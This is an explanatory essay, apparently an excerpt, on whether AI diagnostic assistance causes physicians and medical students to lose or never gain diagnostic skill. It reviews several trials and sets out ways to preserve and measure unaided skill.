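The result supports the idea that an AI teaches more by asking questions than by answering them. The students who worked alone did worst, so the result does not support the idea that any use of AI prevents learning. These students had to struggle with the cases, as Bajaj and Sakran recommend, but struggling may teach little if nobody points out what the student missed.

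The evidence is weak, though. A single case can favor one group by luck, for instance if its practice sessions covered a similar disease. The researchers randomized 496 students but analyzed only 389, leaving out more than a fifth. If less motivated students quit the group that faced constant questions because they found them tiresome, that group's results would look better than they should. Even in the best group, three-quarters of the students missed the diagnosis.

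Other trials tested students after taking the AI away. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes one at Jinan University in which 125 third-year medical students spent a week reviewing orthopedics with either ChatGPT or ordinary internet resources. The ChatGPT group scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on an exam without AI. In *Effect of an AI-Assisted Positron Emission Tomography/Computed Tomography Analysis Platform* (Zhang, 2026), 66 medical imaging students took a test on ordinary workstations. Those who had trained with AI had a median score of 21 out of 30, compared with 16.5 for the others. They were better at locating and interpreting abnormalities, but not at describing their shape or measuring their size.

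These results count against the strongest fears about never-skilling, but they come from short courses. Turney, Young and colleagues, in *AI Use for Medical Students*, found very few studies of the question, and those showed more consistent benefits for basic knowledge than for complex reasoning. None of this shows what happens to a trainee who has an AI list for every patient over several years. The physician Rachael Bedard describes this worry from a teacher's perspective in her Straits Times essay *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse* (2026). She is confident in her own mastery and uses AI to keep up with new facts, but her students don't yet have that mastery.

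Some evidence suggests how mis-skilling could begin. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave 111 novice medical students explanations from an AI. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly less accurate, and correct ones did not significantly improve them. The trial doesn't establish that such errors last, because a student who accepts a wrong explanation once may still unlearn it.

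### When a skill can safely lapse

Physicians have given up skills before. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He says that 15 to 20 years later, surgeons can treat many of those complications without opening it. Clinicians interviewed about computer-read heart tracings for *Contrasting Attitudes Towards Current and Future AI Applications* (2024) also said that doctors have been losing skills for a while, although most of those interviewed wanted to protect clinical skills.

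Physicians can reasonably let a skill lapse if the tool that replaces it is always available and something other than that skill catches the tool's errors. Keyhole surgery came to meet both conditions fairly well, because the instruments are available for every operation and a surgeon can often see a complication and treat it with the same instruments. Adding up a risk score by hand is also a skill physicians could reasonably let lapse, because a simple calculator does it reliably and anyone can check the sum.

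Losing diagnostic skill is a different problem when the physician is the only check on an AI list, because the skill that would lapse is the one that catches the list's errors. Van de Sande and colleagues are otherwise relaxed about skill reallocation, but they consider it unsafe when institutions fail to preserve the human abilities needed if the automation is missing, degraded or misleading.

Losing diagnostic skill could do more harm while the AI is running than when it is unavailable, because physicians would miss more of its errors. Suppose their unaided accuracy falls from 70% to 50%, as in the earlier table. If the AI is unavailable for 10 patients, physicians will misdiagnose five of them instead of three. Now suppose the AI is available for 1,000 patients and makes 150 errors. If physicians accept all its correct suggestions but reject its errors in half of the cases they would have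 diagnosed correctly alone, they will catch about 37 errors instead of about 52. In this example, the lost skill leads to two more misdiagnoses during the outage and 15 more while the AI is running.

A hospital could reduce the second loss with checks that don't depend on the physician's own diagnostic ability. A scan can show a clot regardless of what anyone believed beforehand, and follow-up calls can find patients who didn't recover. But someone has to consider a clot before ordering the scan, and a follow-up call may come too late for an aortic dissection. A second AI might help if its errors differ from the first one's. Until a hospital has shown that such checks catch most errors, its physicians need to maintain their ability to make a differential diagnosis without AI.

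### Ways to keep and measure skill

In *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, Diaz (2026) reports that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment. The most common proposal is regular work without AI. Bajaj and Sakran compare it to the US aviation regulator's advice that pilots should sometimes fly without autopilot. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest setting aside periods of routine work or simulation with the AI disabled, and Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend the same for trainees.

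No study in medicine has tested whether such a schedule preserves diagnostic skill, and two findings suggest that time without AI may not be enough. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their later examinations without AI, so if their decline was real, that much unaided practice didn't prevent it. The Chinese students without AI had the most unaided practice and did worst. Sessions without AI would probably work better with feedback. For example, a physician could write a full differential diagnosis for a closed case, compare it with the final diagnosis, and discuss the omissions with a colleague.

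There is better evidence for AI tutors that ask questions before giving answers, though it comes mostly from studies of students. *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (2026) describes a randomized study in which medical students interviewed a simulated patient while an AI tutor guided their questions but avoided revealing the diagnosis. These students did better on a final examination than students who practiced with structured cases and no LLM. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarizes an experiment in high school mathematics in which unrestricted AI improved students' performance during practice but lowered their scores when they later worked without it. A tutor designed to guide them largely avoided this harm.

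The pattern isn't universal. In one trial in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, guided use raised later scores by 0.86 standard deviations and unguided use by only 0.09. In another, neither made a clear difference. It also isn't known whether experienced physicians would tolerate a tutor that questions them during a busy clinic. Questions may suit teaching sessions better than urgent care, where a delay can harm the patient.

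Whatever a clinic tries, it needs to measure how well its physicians diagnose without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately, because a good combined result can hide a decline in the physician's own skill. A clinic that uses cognitive forcing already records physicians' first diagnoses and can track their accuracy over time. But these diagnoses may understate what physicians can do. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected help from an AI. Occasional tests in which physicians know they won't get AI help would measure their skill more fairly.

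Such a test would need about 350 answers before and 350 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 70% to 60%. Twenty physicians could provide these by each answering 18 vignettes per round, which is enough to judge the group but not any one physician. The two rounds should be equally difficult, and a comparison group that doesn't use AI would help separate the effect of AI from that of other changes, which the Polish study could not do. Some of the vignettes should be ones that the clinic's AI gets wrong, since a physician who has come to make the same errors as the AI may do well on all the others.
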